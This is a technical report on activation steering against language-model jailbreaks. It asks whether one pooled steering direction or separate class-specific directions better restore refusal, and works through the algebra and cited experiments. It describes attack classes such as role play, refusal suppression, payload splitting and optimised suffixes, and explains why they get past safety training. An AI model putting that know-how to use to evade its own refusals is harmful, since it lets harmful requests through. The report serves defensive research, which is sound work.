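# Activation steering against jailbreaks: one universal direction or a separate correction for each attack class?

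## What is activation steering, and how is a direction against jailbreaks computed?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The model's operator adds a fixed vector to the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, or subtracts one from them. Researchers have used the technique to reduce toxic output and flattery, among other things. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safety training, the aim is to restore the refusal that the prompt has suppressed. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers and people who host open-weight models can use it, but chat users cannot.

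A defender who uses activation steering must choose between computing one vector from all kinds of jailbreaks together and computing a separate vector for each kind. The better choice depends largely on what the vectors are computed from.

### Jailbreaks, attack classes and harm categories

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to such a request by submitting a modified version of it. The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. An ASR is only as accurate as the judgments of which answers are harmful. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) used two language models as judges and then read answers themselves. They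 found that one attack, with an ASR of 85.5% on Qwen1.5 14B Chat, had in many cases only made the model repeat the question.

An attack class is a family of jailbreaks that use the same technique. In role play, the user asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. In refusal suppression, the user tells the model not to use the phrases with which models usually decline. In payload splitting, the user breaks the sensitive words into fragments that the model has to reassemble. An optimised suffix is a string of characters, often gibberish, that the attacker finds with a search algorithm and appends to the request.

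The attack class is independent of the harm category, which is the subject of the request, such as fraud or violence. A request about either subject can use role play or a split payload. If a researcher computed one vector from role-play prompts about fraud and another from split payloads about violence, any difference between the vectors could come from the technique or the subject. Ball and colleagues avoided this problem by applying each jailbreak technique to the same 352 harmful requests.

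Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for why such different techniques work. The first is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In refusal suppression, for example, the prompt gives harmless-looking instructions about wording. Following them makes the usual opening of a refusal unlikely, and once the model has begun an answer, it tends to carry on because of what it learned from ordinary text. When the researchers inverted the instructions to invite apologies and caveats, GPT-4 gave no restricted answer to any request in the test set.

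Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding, or one in fragments, even though its safety training included nothing in that form. It then answers as if the request were harmless. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds a third weakness, lack of robustness. Safety training has too few examples of some of the kinds of input it covers, and small adversarial changes to a prompt can exploit these gaps. Optimised suffixes seem to fit best here. The taxonomy also has a category for attacks that combine several weaknesses.

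Wei and colleagues tested their account by using it to design new attacks, which succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. This is decent support, but it comes only from prompts and answers. If role play changes the balance between a model's aims, while payload splitting works because safety training doesn't cover it, one correction may not fix both, and finding out requires looking at the activations.

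### From prompts to a direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in most of the models discussed here, and sends this vector through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions that happen in layer $\ell$, for the token at position $i$, as

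$$\tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Because attention draws on all earlier tokens, the vector at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request.

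Steering rests on the hypothesis that a model represents features such as sentiment or refusal along directions in this space, so that moving an activation along the right direction gives more of the feature. The standard estimate of such a direction is the mean difference. One chooses two sets of prompts that differ in the feature of interest, $D^+$ and $D^-$. One runs the model on each prompt and records the activation $h$ at one layer and one token position. Then one averages within each set and subtracts:

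$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

If the prompts come in pairs, this equals the average of the differences within the pairs.

An invented example with three dimensions shows what the subtraction keeps. Suppose that the first number is high when the model is about to refuse, that the second grows with the length of the prompt, and that the third depends on the topic. (Real activations have no such labelled axes.) Three harmful requests, each with and without a role-play jailbreak, give these activations:

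| Request | Without jailbreak | With jailbreak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 4, 2) | (−4, 3, 0) |
| B | (4, 0, −1) | (2, 3, 0) | (−2, 3, 1) |
| C | (6, 2, 0) | (3, 5, −1) | (−3, 3, −1) |
| Average | (5, 1, ⅓) | (2, 4, ⅓) | (−3, 3, 0) |

The jailbreak vector is $v = (-3, 3, 0)$. The first component is the intended drop in refusal. The second is an unwanted increase in prompt length, which is just as large. A thousand more pairs would not remove it, because every jailbroken prompt is longer than its plain version and averaging cancels only differences that vary from pair to pair. The third component, topic, is zero because both sides contain the same requests, and the small differences that remain point in different directions and cancel out.

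### Three contrasts and what they pick up

The example used the same contrast as Ball and colleagues, who compare a request with and without a jailbreak. For each technique, they took 282 such pairs and recorded the activation at the last token of the instruction. The resulting jailbreak vector captures the whole shift that the technique causes. Harm category cancels out because both prompts in a pair make the same request, but the vector still includes the effects of prompt length, the persona in a role-play prompt, the odd layout of a split payload and the gibberish in a suffix.

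Arditi and colleagues computed what they call the refusal direction by contrasting 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones, none of which contained a jailbreak. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so the two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal, and the vector mixes the two. The names in the literature reflect this mixture, as Ball and colleagues compute nearly the same quantity and call it a harmfulness vector. They controlled the wording more carefully by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the same words and the same structure. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from attack benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

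*False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect malicious input. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words, and they did poorly once the researchers controlled for these patterns. A mean difference is not a probe, but it relies on the same kind of contrast and has no better way to distinguish dangerous requests from words that often appear in them.

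A third contrast is between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean activation of the answered requests from the mean of the refused ones, using plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It uses 50 successful attacks and 50 refused ones, and its vector points the other way, from refusal to jailbreak.

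Because the requests on both sides are harmful, this contrast comes closer to isolating the behaviour. But the requests that succeed are not a random sample. If the model answers questions about petty fraud more readily than questions about weapons, the vector will contain some of the difference between fraud and weapons. If most of the successes come from one attack class, the vector will contain features specific to that class.

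Zhao and colleagues compute a complementary vector from harmful and harmless requests that the model responded to in the same way. Because harmfulness varies while the type of response doesn't, this vector separates harmfulness from refusal, two things that the refusal direction combines.

An unbalanced set of prompts can mix an unrelated topic into a steering vector and make it less effective. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a small experiment on ten concepts unrelated to jailbreaks. It compared a data set with natural proportions of topics to one of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. The steering score of grand-mean centring, a mean-based method, fell from 0.565 on the natural data to 0.306 on the skewed data. The vector computed from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction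 of the over-represented topic (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Removing the topic direction, which was identified using the true topic labels, brought the score back up to 0.583. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) treats this mixing of several concepts into one direction as a general property of mean differences.

### Adding, subtracting, removing

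With a vector in hand, a defence can do three things to an activation $h$. It can add a vector that points towards refusal,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength. It can subtract a vector that points towards a jailbreak, $h' = h - \alpha v$. Or it can remove the projection of the activation onto a jailbreak direction, which deletes whatever component lies along it:

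$$h' = h - (\hat{v}^{\top} h)\,\hat{v}, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A defence adds the refusal direction and the vector of Zhao and colleagues, because both point towards refusal, but it subtracts a jailbreak vector.

In the invented example, suppose a new jailbroken request has activation (2, 4, 1). Subtracting $v = (-3, 3, 0)$ with a multiplier of 1 gives (5, 1, 1), which is close to the average of the plain requests and returns refusal to its old level. Removing the projection onto $v$ gives (3, 3, 1). This corrects the activation less because it sets the component along $v$ to zero, while plain harmful requests have a nonzero component along $v$.

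Now take a short, harmless request with activation (0, 1, 3). Subtraction shifts every input by the same amount, so it turns this activation into (3, −2, 3), well towards refusal. Removing the projection shifts each input only by as much of the direction as it contains, so this activation barely moves, to (0.5, 0.5, 3).

The unwanted refusal in this toy case also occurs in real models. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at a single layer, chat models refused harmless requests, including one for the benefits of yoga. This is called over-refusal, and it is a risk for any defence that steers all inputs.

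Wei, Li and colleagues get round part of the difficulty by removing less. They run the model with the image and without it, take the shift $\Delta h$ that the image causes, and remove only the part of that shift that lies along the unit jailbreak direction $d$:

$$h' = h - (\Delta h^{\top} d)\,d \qquad \text{if} \qquad \frac{\Delta h^{\top} d}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert} > 0.2$$

The threshold works because the ratio tended to exceed 0.3 for successful attacks and stay below 0.1 for harmless inputs. On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ASR for one set of harmful requests with images fell from 84.9% to 12.4%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. The method requires a version of the same input without the attack, which is easy to get for an image attack by removing the image. In a text jailbreak, the request and its wrapping are one string, so the defence would first have to identify which words to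 remove.

### Layer, token position and multiplier

A mean difference can be computed at every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose which to use. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction (the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn). They tested the candidates on a separate validation set and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour. Ball and colleagues chose the last token of the instruction and a middle layer in advance, for example layer 20 in models with 13 or 14 billion parameters. When they varied the layer on one model, other middle layers worked about as well, while vectors from early and late layers stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues steered at every layer instead of searching for the best one.

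Research outside jailbreaking also supports the preference for middle layers. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested different layers of a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters and found that the effect peaked near the middle, around layer 13. They also compared four places within a layer for reading the activation, and the residual stream after the whole layer tended to work best.

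Trying every option takes time, so *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) narrows the search with a discriminability index, $d'$. The index measures how far apart the activations of both sets lie when projected onto the line between their means, relative to their spread. Layers where the sets overlap can be ruled out before generating any text.

Of the three settings, the multiplier needs the most careful tuning. A value that is too small leaves the jailbreak working, while one that is too large worsens responses to harmless requests and can degrade the text itself. Im and Li used validation data to choose from six values between 0.5 and 3. Ball and colleagues used 1 throughout, after scaling all their vectors to the same length. Without that scaling, a technique that changes the prompt drastically could yield a longer vector, which might look like a better defence only because it changed the activations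 more. One value may not suit every attack class. Zhao and colleagues found that the strength needed to restore refusal grows almost linearly with how far an attack has moved the activation away from refusal, and that this distance differs between attack classes.

### Why the mean difference, and not another method

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how other methods progressed from subtracting the activations of a single pair of prompts, to averaging over many pairs, to training classifiers or using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Another option is to use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many rarely active features, but according to the same paper they have not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings.

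Im and Li give a theoretical reason for preferring the average. Suppose one wants a single vector $v$ that carries each activation $h_-$ in the undesired set as close as possible to its partner $h_+$ in the desired set. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

and the minimum lies at $v = \mathbb{E}(h_+ - h_-)$, the mean difference. This is the familiar fact that the mean minimises squared error, so the theorem is not deep, but it makes plain what the method optimises. Principal components optimise something else. If topic varies more than refusal does in the data, the first component will tend to follow topic. A component also has no sign: as *EasySteer* (2025) notes, $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid answers, and one has to check afterwards which end is which. A classifier usually finds roughly the right direction but says little about how far to move along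 it.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours, including refusal, using the same model and layer and tuning the multiplier for each method. In multiple-choice tests, the mean difference gave the highest probability of the desired answer on all seven. For refusal it reached 87.5%, against 79.2% for the classifier and about 64% for both versions of principal components. With free-form answers, however, the mean difference led on only four behaviours, including refusal by a small margin. The classifier led on the other three, including corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) by a wide margin.

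These tests all used one fairly small model and none involved a jailbreak, so they only justify the mean difference as a sensible default. In the same tests, on multiple-choice questions about refusal where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 33.5 percentage points. The vector fits the cases that need correcting, and its calculation doesn't account for cases the model already gets right.

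By the theorem, the mean difference is the single shift with the lowest average squared error over the pairs used to compute it. If those pairs all come from one attack class, it is the best single shift for that class by this measure. A mean difference computed from ten classes is the best compromise among them, which may be a good correction for each class or for none.

### Three vectors with one name

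Claims about a universal direction against jailbreaks can refer to any of three vectors. A pooled direction comes from all attack classes together. With $K$ classes and a jailbreak vector $v_k$ for each, the simplest version is

$$v_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

which gives every class the same weight. Averaging over all prompts at once gives more weight to classes with more prompts.

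One can also take the vector of a single class, such as role play, and test whether it transfers to every other class, as Ball and colleagues did. If a role-play vector stops attacks with optimised suffixes, the two classes must have something in common that relates to refusal, however different the prompts look.

The refusal direction, finally, comes from harmful and harmless requests without any jailbreak. It is universal because its calculation doesn't use attack classes, which also means that every class is unseen. A pooled direction averages over all the classes, so a fair test on unfamiliar attacks has to leave the tested class out of the average.

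Evidence that one of these vectors works does not automatically apply to the others. The success of a role-play vector against suffix attacks shows that the two classes overlap, but an average over twenty classes might work less well, because averaging can cancel the parts in which the classes differ.

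## When does averaging over attack classes cancel what is specific to each?

How much a defence loses by averaging depends on how similar the jailbreak vectors are and on whether their differences affect refusal. The algebra below is elementary, and any step without a citation is original to this report. Most published work on averaged steering vectors is about behaviours other than jailbreaks, so it can test only parts of the argument.

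### Shared component and class remainder

Take $K$ attack classes with jailbreak vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$. The shared component $s$ is their equally weighted average, $v_{\text{pool}}$, and the class remainder $u_k$ is whatever is left of class $k$'s vector after subtracting $s$:

$$v_k = s + u_k$$

Adding up the remainders gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k - K s = 0$$

The remainders therefore cancel whatever the attacks are, so the cancellation is not evidence about jailbreaks. With two classes, the remainders are always exact opposites, even if the two jailbreak vectors are almost identical.

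The angles between remainders can mislead in the same way. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if one subtracts the mean from $K$ vectors and the results have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$. For 13 attack classes this is −0.083 whatever the original vectors were, so the negative value is not evidence that the classes push the model in slightly opposed directions. The researchers discarded evidence from their earlier report for this reason and recommend looking at how widely the individual cosines spread around the average.

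The size of the remainders is more informative. Because they sum to zero, the squared lengths split neatly:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert v_k\rVert^2 = \lVert s\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert u_k\rVert^2$$

The last term is the mean squared error that remains after subtracting $s$ from every class. By Im and Li's theorem, no other single vector leaves a smaller error. They add that the vector with the lowest average error need not be best for every sample. Likewise, one unusual class can have a large remainder while the average error stays small.

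### Does refusal depend on the remainders?

Suppose two attack classes displace activations by $v_1 = (1, 1)$ and $v_2 = (1, -1)$. The average displacement is $(1, 0)$, and the remainders are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Subtracting the average from a jailbroken activation leaves it displaced only by its class's remainder. This corrects both attacks completely if refusal depends only on the first coordinate, but does nothing if refusal depends only on the second.

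The second possibility requires refusal to fail when the second coordinate moves in either direction, because both vectors are supposed to come from attacks that work. If refusal simply fell as the coordinate rose, $(1, 1)$ would weaken refusal and $(1, -1)$ would strengthen it, so class 2 would not be a jailbreak. Refusal could fail in both directions if the model refuses only prompts that roughly resemble those in its safety training, and attacks can depart from those prompts in several directions.

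The simpler case works out better for averaging. Suppose that the loss of refusal is a weighted sum of the coordinates, $w^{\top}h$. Class $k$ then weakens refusal by $w^{\top}v_k$, which is positive for every attack that works. The average has the effect $w^{\top}s$, which is a mean of positive numbers and so must be positive too. Averaging cannot cancel the correction here. It can only get the amount wrong, by

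$$w^{\top}(v_k - s) = w^{\top}u_k$$

With $w = (1, 0.5)$, for example, class 1 weakens refusal by 1.5 and class 2 by 0.5. Subtracting the average corrects both by 1. This leaves a third of the first attack's effect and makes the model more likely to refuse a request under the second attack than the same request without it. Multiplying the correction by 1.5 would counter both attacks, but it would also push harmless prompts further towards refusal.

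So the argument for class-specific directions is stronger if attacks can break refusal through several separate features than if they all work through one, as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues might suggest.

Steering vectors can also differ a lot and still have similar average effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. No format clearly steered better than the others, and behaviours that responded well with one format tended to respond well with the rest. However, the individual questions that responded to steering varied much more between formats, and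 for some pairs of formats the correlation was negative. An average success rate could therefore obscure a dependence on the remainders.

Other research finds that the best correction varies from input to input. *Curveball Steering* (2026) computes a separate displacement for each activation. For corrigibility, the cosines between these displacements and the overall mean difference fell into several distinct groups, so a single direction would have to compromise between them. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a single direction over-corrects some inputs and under-corrects others. They tested a method that groups activations into clusters and picks a direction for each input. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it improved the product of the truthful and informative answer rates by an average of 9.9% over the best single-direction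 baseline. A little of the gain may come from having an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters. Still, the result suggests that averaging discarded something that mattered for truthfulness, though it leaves open whether the same is true of refusal under attack.

### How much of each class the average keeps

To see how quickly averaging dilutes a class, suppose that all $K$ jailbreak vectors have length 1 and that every pair has the same cosine $\rho$. Expanding the squared length of the average gives $K$ terms equal to 1 and $K(K-1)$ terms equal to $\rho$:

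$$\lVert s\rVert^2 = \frac{K + K(K-1)\rho}{K^2} = \frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

The dot product of the average with any one class vector comes to the same number:

$$s^{\top}v_k = \frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K} = \lVert s\rVert^2$$

Dividing by the two lengths, $\lVert s\rVert$ and 1, gives the cosine:

$$\cos(s, v_k) = \lVert s\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

The length of the average therefore equals its cosine with each class. The table gives the values for 13 classes. It also shows how far a jailbroken activation remains from its plain version after steering, if the attack moved the activation by a distance of 1.

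| Cosine between classes | Length of the average and its cosine with each class | Distance left after subtracting the average | Distance left after subtracting the average rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

A larger multiplier restores the lost length. At $\rho = 0.1$, a multiplier of about 2.4 brings the average back to length 1, but its cosine with each class is still 0.41. Steering with the rescaled vector leaves the activation further from its plain version than the jailbreak did.

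A strong push can still restore refusal if part of it points in the right direction, but the rest moves the activation in other directions. At $\rho = 0.1$, the defence needs a multiplier of 5.9 to undo the whole displacement along a class's own direction. This also moves the activation at right angles to that direction by 2.2 times the displacement the attack caused, which may well damage the text. At $\rho = 0.5$, the multiplier is 1.9 and the movement at right angles is 0.9 times the attack's displacement.

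Dilution gets worse as the number of classes grows. With $\rho = 0.1$, the average has a cosine of 0.74 with each class when there are two classes and 0.41 when there are 13. As more classes are added, the cosine approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.32. A pooled direction that works on two or three attack classes may therefore do worse on a longer list, even if the new classes are no more unusual than the old ones.

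However, pooling has an advantage against an unseen attack class. If the new class also has cosine $\rho$ with each of the 13 known ones, its cosine with the average is $\rho / \lVert s\rVert$. This is 0.68 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.24 for $\rho = 0.1$, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 for the vector of any single known class.

The cosines between real jailbreak vectors vary from pair to pair. For vectors of length 1, the length formula is still exact if $\rho$ is the average pairwise cosine, and the length equals the average of the classes' cosines with $s$. Classes that resemble many others lie closer to $s$ than unusual ones do. The average vanishes only when the mean pairwise cosine reaches $-1/(K-1)$, which is $-1/12$ for 13 classes. Dilution is a more realistic concern than complete cancellation, and its severity depends on the cosines between real jailbreak vectors, which researchers such as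 Ball and colleagues have measured.

Braun's experiments provide some evidence that an average steers badly when the activation differences behind it point in different directions. When the differences for a behaviour disagreed in this way, their average was short compared with a typical difference, as the formula implies. Behaviours with better agreement responded more strongly to steering, and fewer of their answers moved the wrong way. Across all behaviours, about a third of answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. A shorter paper on the same work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), also found that the mean cosine between differences predicts both the size and the reliability of the effect. This correlation has another possible explanation. A model may have no clear linear representation of some behaviours,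 in which case splitting the data into classes would not help.

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), merging the vectors for different behaviours into one had a substantial effect in the intended direction only for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. Adding the separate vectors at different places in the model worked better and reliably steered two behaviours. Vectors for different behaviours can also point in partly opposite directions. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, compared with 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone.

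Pooling jailbreak vectors ought to be easier than merging tone vectors, because the attacks all suppress refusal and a defence needs to correct only the current attack. A merged tone vector has to produce all the tones at once, and each is a separate goal.

A closer parallel comes from computer security. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) computed one correction for each of nine classes of code vulnerability. As a check, they reversed the corrections and applied them all together, which should have made the code less secure. When the corrections were mean differences, the share of secure programs from a 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 76.8% to 75.5%. With two of the three other methods of computing them, it rose slightly. Yu and colleagues guess that the corrections partly cancelled in some critical directions, but they did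 not test this. Another possible explanation is that reversing a vector that makes code more secure doesn't make code less secure.

### Which classes count for more?

So far every class has had equal weight. Suppose instead that a researcher averages over all prompts at once, and that 900 of them belong to class 1 and 100 to class 2. With the same two vectors as before, the pooled direction becomes

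$$0.9\,(1, 1) + 0.1\,(1, -1) = (1,\ 0.8)$$

Subtracting it from a class 1 displacement leaves $(0, 0.2)$, which is nearly a full correction. Subtracting it from a class 2 displacement leaves $(0, -1.8)$, which is further off on the second coordinate than with no defence. Equal weighting would have left $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$.

Weighting by examples gives a mean squared error of 0.36 over the thousand prompts, compared with 1 for equal weighting, so it is the better choice if future attacks arrive in the same proportions. But the proportions in a research data set usually reflect which jailbreaks were easy to collect, and an attacker can switch to the class that the defence handles worst. Equal weighting is safer against such an attacker in this example.

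A weakness of equal weighting is that the average depends on what the researcher counts as a class. If a researcher lists twelve variants of role play separately and payload splitting once, role play supplies twelve of the thirteen vectors. Suppose the twelve variants all have the vector $(1, 1)$ and payload splitting has $(1, -1)$. The average is then about $(1, 0.85)$, slightly more lopsided than the average from 900 and 100 examples.

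Wang and colleagues treat the mean of their cluster directions as identical to the overall mean difference. In general, the two are equal only if the clusters are the same size, because the first gives each cluster equal weight and the second gives each example equal weight.

A plain average also gives longer vectors more weight. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest vector for a personality trait was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and that the trait with the longest vector changed from layer to layer. If two jailbreak vectors are at right angles and one is 2.8 times as long as the other, their plain average has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter one.

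Scaling the vectors to equal length before averaging removes this imbalance, but it doesn't guarantee equal effects on behaviour. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports experiments that combined vectors for two traits at a time. Every method of combining them reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated. This dominance seemed more pronounced with vectors of equal length, although the text was more coherent. A model can respond more strongly to a step in one direction than to an equally long step in another, so a careful defender would check the effect on refusal separately for each attack class.

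### Features that the classes share by accident

The attack classes may share features that have nothing to do with why the attacks work. Averaging over classes leaves prompt length and the wrapper (the attack text around the request) in the vector, just as averaging over pairs did.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) illustrates how much similarity an irrelevant shared component can create. The study grouped a small language model's activations into clusters and found that the cluster centres had a mean cosine similarity of 0.362. Subtracting the overall mean activation reduced this to 0.002, so practically all of the similarity came from an offset shared by every activation. Subtracting activations on plain prompts from those on jailbroken prompts removes such an offset from a jailbreak vector, but it does not remove the effect of the wrapper, which is present only in the jailbroken prompts.

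A small calculation shows what this could do to the cosines. Let every jailbreak vector consist of the same wrapper effect $g$, of length $\gamma$, and a class-specific part of length 1. Suppose that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two classes is then

$$\rho = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

If the wrapper effect is as strong as the class-specific part, the cosine between two classes' vectors is 0.5, even though the classes share only the presence of a wrapper. Similar vectors therefore needn't come from similar mechanisms, even if similar mechanisms produce similar vectors, as Ball and colleagues hypothesize. With 13 such classes, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.96 with $g$, so it almost entirely represents the presence of a wrapper. Subtracting it will do little to restore refusal unless the wrapper effect itself weakens refusal.

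One of Braun's comparisons suggests that such agreement occurs in practice. Some prompt formats placed an instruction before each question, encouraging the behaviour on one side of the pair and discouraging it on the other. In the versions without a filled-in answer, the activation differences were so similar that for most behaviours ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, with a cosine above 0.95. Yet these vectors steered no better than those from other formats. This is probably because the same added text caused much the same shift in every pair, whether or not that shift was useful for steering.

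A researcher can check for this problem by putting the same wrappers around harmless requests and computing the mean difference from those. If the result closely matches the pooled direction, much of that direction probably reflects the wrapper. Subtracting all of the overlap would be risky, though, because a role-play wrapper may make a model less inclined to refuse even when the request is harmless.

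### When too few examples make pooling the better choice

A vector computed from a handful of prompts contains a lot of chance variation. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) works through the algebra for averages over the tokens of a text. Averaging $n$ noisy vectors preserves the part they share and shrinks the noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cosine between two averages rises with the number of vectors in each. For the same reason, when jailbreak vectors are compared, an attack class with few examples will look less like the others than it really is.

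Pooling reduces this noise but introduces the class remainder as an error. Suppose that there are $n$ pairs of prompts for each of $K$ classes, and that individual differences scatter around their class vector with total variance $\tau^2$. The expected squared errors for class $k$ are

$$\text{class-specific: } \frac{\tau^2}{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \lVert u_k\rVert^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{Kn}$$

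The class-specific error disappears as examples accumulate, while the pooled error never falls below $\lVert u_k\rVert^2$. Pooling gives the smaller error when

$$n < \frac{\tau^2\,(1 - 1/K)}{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}$$

Braun's data allow a rough estimate of when pooling helps. With the standard prompt format, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviours. For a class vector of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a $\tau^2$ of about 23. With 13 classes, pooling would then have the smaller error below about 46 pairs per class if $\rho = 0.5$, and below about 26 if $\rho = 0.1$. Ball and colleagues had 282 pairs for each technique, well above both thresholds, so noise would give them little reason to pool. The threshold could also be much lower. If jailbreak pairs agree as closely as the pairs in Braun's instruction formats, two or three pairs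 per class might be enough for separate vectors to do as well as pooling.

These thresholds weight all errors in the activation equally. If refusal doesn't depend on the remainders, the term $\lVert u_k\rVert^2$ doesn't weaken the defence, and pooling is worthwhile at any sample size because it still reduces noise. But if refusal depends heavily on the remainders, even a noisy class-specific vector may be better than a precise average.

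Another option is to leave out of the average the vectors that disagree with the rest. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tested this with mean directions from five pairs of instructions for the same concept, keeping only the largest group in which every pair of directions had a cosine above 0.7. In one case, the reduced average beat the full one in 67% of comparisons at the same layer and strength, and the text was more coherent. The benefit depended strongly on the model, and when the search over layers and strengths was unrestricted, the mean difference was close to zero (−0.04).

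When instruction pairs are averaged to represent a concept, a pair that differs from the rest is probably just a poor example of that concept. But an attack class that differs from the rest may break refusal in a different way. Dropping it would make the average fit the remaining classes better, but would leave the defence with no correction designed for that attack.

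## What happens when one direction is tested on many attack classes?

Ball and colleagues came closest to answering this question when they computed a jailbreak vector for each of about a dozen attack classes and tested every vector on every class. On the four models with full results, the vectors stopped 99.7% of attacks from their own class and 97.3% of attacks from other classes. They did not test a direction pooled across classes, and a literature search found no experiment that compares one with class-specific directions on text jailbreaks. Any conclusion about pooling from these results is therefore an inference from how single-class vectors behave.

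### How the experiment worked

The first preprint, Ball (2024), covered 24 jailbreak types on one model, Vicuna 13B. The final version, published in March 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, covers 26 types and seven open-weight chat models. Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B Chat and MPT 7B Chat are easy to jailbreak. The other three, all Llama models from Meta, resist most of the attacks.

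Most of the attacks come from *Jailbroken*, and each type counts as a separate attack class even when it closely resembles another. In two types, for example, the attacker asks for the answer as a Wikipedia article, and the only difference is whether the prompt ends with a heading for the title. Ball and colleagues first ran every type on 352 harmful requests. They kept the types that worked well enough for a vector to be meaningful, which left 13 classes for each Vicuna model, 12 for Qwen and 14 for MPT.

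For each remaining class, they computed the vector from 282 requests. From the other 70, they picked 20 on which the attack had succeeded, so the ASR before steering was 100%. They then subtracted a vector at every token in one middle layer, and a classifier and a human reader judged whether the model still gave a harmful answer. All the vectors had the same length, and a random vector of that length served as a control, since any disturbance might break an attack.

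The vectors average over all 282 pairs, including those in which the jailbreak failed. On Vicuna 13B, the attack that hides a request among poetry tasks succeeded on only 33% of requests, so most of the pairs averaged into its vector probably came from failed attempts. Subtracting this vector still stopped nearly 99% of the attacks that had succeeded, across all classes. The poetry attack seems to move activations towards compliance even when the model refuses.

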